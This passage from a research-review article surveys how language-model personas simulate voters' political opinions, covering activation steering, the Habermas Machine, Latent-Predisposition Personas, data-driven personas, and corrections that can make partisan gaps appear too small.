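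Steering along a direction learned from real voters doesn't guarantee realistic simulated voters either. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) compared a Llama model's activations for 100 White participants in the 2020 American National Election Study with those for 100 Black, Hispanic or Asian participants. It then steered 200 simulated voters along the difference between the two sets of activations. The share voting Democratic rose from 58 percent to 65 percent at a strength of 1, 73 percent at 2 and 99 percent at 4, even though the difference between the real groups was modest.

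Researchers therefore need to compare internal directions with surveys of voters. *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026) proposes measuring how strongly personas activate each party's representation inside a model, then comparing the pattern across groups with voter surveys.

### Drafting common positions

Some systems are designed to find a statement that a divided group can accept. The best known is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Each member of a small group writes an opinion, and a language model drafts several group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a simulated vote picks the winner. The members then write criticisms, which the system uses to revise the statement.

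Real people provide the opinions, criticisms and final ratings, while models write the drafts and predict the rankings. False polarization could affect the predictions, but each one starts from what the member wrote, so the system doesn't have to rely on a stereotype of the member's party. The members can also reject a bad statement. In the experiments, people tended to prefer the system's statements to ones written by human mediators.

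If a developer replaced the members with personas, there would be nobody to correct the model. In the minimum-wage example, if people accept a compromise at most one step from their favorite answer, 88 percent of real Republicans would accept a small raise, but only 58 percent of the first model's Republicans would. A system that required two-thirds support in each party would therefore reject the small raise, even though nearly everyone would accept it.

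*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) tested ways of choosing such statements with personas as the voters. In one analysis, it sorted the personas into conservatives and progressives by keywords in their descriptions, so "libertarian" and "family values" both counted as conservative. Simulated voters are useful for comparing voting rules cheaply, but real conservatives and progressives may not accept the statements that simulated ones do.

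### Giving simulated people lasting disagreements

Simulated partisans follow their party too closely, and making their answers more random only makes them inconsistent. Bang, Kim and Min try to solve this with Latent-Predisposition Personas, which give each simulated person stable reasons to depart from the party line. The method starts with the same profiles as the standard personas and then follows four steps.

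First, a random draw adds three kinds of traits to the prompt:

| Trait | How the method assigns it |
|---|---|
| Political engagement | High for 25 percent of people, medium for 35 percent, low for 40 percent |
| Values | Each of six values, such as tradition or security, is "not very," "somewhat" or "very" important |
| Departures on each issue | The person is more liberal than, more conservative than or about the same as people who share their politics |

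Highly engaged personas never depart from their party, because politically engaged people have the most consistent opinions. Personas with medium engagement depart from their party on about half of the issues, and those with low engagement on about 80 percent. None of these traits come from the real respondents' answers.

Second, the researchers give the model the persona and a survey question and record the probability it assigns to each answer. Third, they sharpen the probabilities so that a simulated person who answers twice usually gives the same answer. They raise each probability to the power of about 6.7 and rescale the results to add up to 100 percent, which turns a 60–40 split into 94–6.

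Fourth, they adjust the answers to match survey totals, either for the whole public or for each party. If 60 percent of simulated people favor a policy and 50 percent of real people do, a sixth of each simulated person's probability of "favor" moves to the next option. The simulated people largely keep their order from most to least in favor.

Matching each party's totals automatically makes the gap between the parties correct, so a better test is whether opinions on different issues are as weakly correlated as they are among real people. On the policy survey, correlations between unrelated issues fell to 1.1 times the human level for Qwen3.8-27B and 1.3 times for Gemma 4 26B. Qwen's simulated people switched sides on 7.4 percent of repeated questions, close to the 8.1 percent among real people.

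Bang, Kim and Min also compared the method with six other kinds of persona, including ones with life stories and instructions to avoid stereotypes. They tested two open models on three surveys, keeping the personas' consistency close to that of real people. The new method's correlations were the most accurate for every combination of model and survey. It removed between a fifth and two-thirds of the best alternative's error beyond the amount by which two samples of real people differ.

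Much of this improvement may come simply from adding variety. In one test, the researchers left the new traits out of the prompt and used the same random departures to shift the answer probabilities directly. This worked nearly as well as the full method with Qwen but hardly helped with Gemma, so Gemma did seem to turn the descriptions into more realistic combinations of opinions.

Several errors remain. GPT-6.1-Sol applied each departure to every question on an issue, so a persona described as "more conservative" on climate gave more conservative answers to every climate question. When the researchers matched each party's totals, a simple instruction to give mixed views worked better for this model. The prompt also has to name each issue, since departures on climate and banking did not affect opinions on taxes.

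The simulated people are also too easy to influence. News stories that framed an issue in a particular way moved real people's opinions by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, but moved Qwen's standard personas by 0.64 and the improved ones by 0.39 to 0.48. A campaign that tested its messages on the improved personas would still overestimate their effect on real people by a factor of about four.

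### Personas built from people's records

Bang, Kim and Min invent the differences between simulated people, while Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, try to find them in records of real behavior. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read a person's movie reviews, shopping history or survey answers, write a description of the person, and guess traits such as age and party. To predict a group's answers, they averaged the percentages the model gave for 30 matching personas.

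Personas built from unrelated records rarely give more accurate predictions than a prompt with a single label, such as "You are male." On the General Social Survey, predictions from the label prompt were off by 15.1 percent. Predictions from personas built from movie reviews were off by 16.9 percent, the same as with a prompt that had no information about the group.

One reason is that Claude often guessed people's traits wrong, which put their personas in the wrong groups. When Lee, Perelli and colleagues sorted personas from other surveys by the respondents' true traits, the error fell in every comparison, but it was often still no lower than the label's error.

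Answers to other questions in the same survey were more useful than the label. The researchers built personas from respondents' true traits and their answers to 80 percent of the General Social Survey's questions, then predicted their answers to the rest. Across three splits of the questions, the average error was 13.4 percent, compared with 14.9 percent for the label.

Latent-Predisposition Personas need only published totals, while the successful data-driven personas need individual people's answers to the same survey. Neither method can replace a survey on a new subject. The published results don't show which is more accurate, because one study measures how opinions fit together and the other measures how far each group's answers are from the real ones. Lee, Perelli and colleagues don't report the direction of the errors, so their personas could still overstate how far apart the parties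 are.

### Correcting too far

Corrections can also make the parties look too similar. The table shows the gap ratio for two kinds of personas after Bang, Kim and Min matched them to the answers of the public as a whole, but not to the answers of each party.

| Survey and model | Standard personas | Latent-Predisposition Personas |
|---|---|---|
| Policy survey, Qwen | 1.60 | 1.12 |
| Policy survey, Gemma | 1.94 | 1.15 |
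| General Social Survey, Qwen | 1.18 | 0.65 |
| General Social Survey, Gemma | 1.48 | 0.76 |
| Spending survey, Qwen | 1.52 | 0.66 |
| Spending survey, Gemma | 1.78 | 0.83 |

The researchers tuned the method on the policy survey, where it worked well. On the other two surveys, it made an exaggerated gap too small. For Qwen on the General Social Survey, the gap went from 18 percent too wide to 35 percent too narrow.

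A repair that matches the public's overall answers can shrink the gap between the parties, because it sets the total variance but not how much of it lies between them. If party explains 10 of 100 units of variance among real people, the other 90 are differences within the parties. A repair that raises the differences within parties to 96 leaves only 4 units between them, which shrinks the gap to √(4 ÷ 10), or 63 percent of its real size. Matching each party's answers separately prevents this but requires a survey that reports answers by party.

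A model trained to describe everyone as moderate could hide real conflict. Even by More in Common's count, about 30 percent of partisans hold views that the other side considers extreme. Small minorities can matter too. If 2 percent of a party's 50 million supporters endorse political violence, that is a million people, and an answer that mentions only the typical supporter leaves them out.

Pushing models toward moderation across the board would also worsen some of their errors. In the study of climate opinions, models mostly portrayed groups as too similar, and base models portrayed partisans as too friendly to each other. A neutral tone also does not mean that a model covers the range of opinion. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports that in tests with OvertonBench, responses that covered more people's views tended to be somewhat less politically neutral.

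These are good arguments against aiming for moderation, but they don't apply to aiming for accuracy. Correcting a model to match surveys would widen the gap it portrays between the parties wherever it underestimates their disagreement. The correction would also keep extreme views if developers matched the whole distribution of answers and not only the average.

However, surveys are least reliable when they measure extreme views. Careless answers can make a small minority look larger than it is, and some people with extreme views may hide them or refuse to take part. A model should therefore give a range when it reports the size of a small violent minority, and on issues nobody has polled, it should label its estimate a guess.
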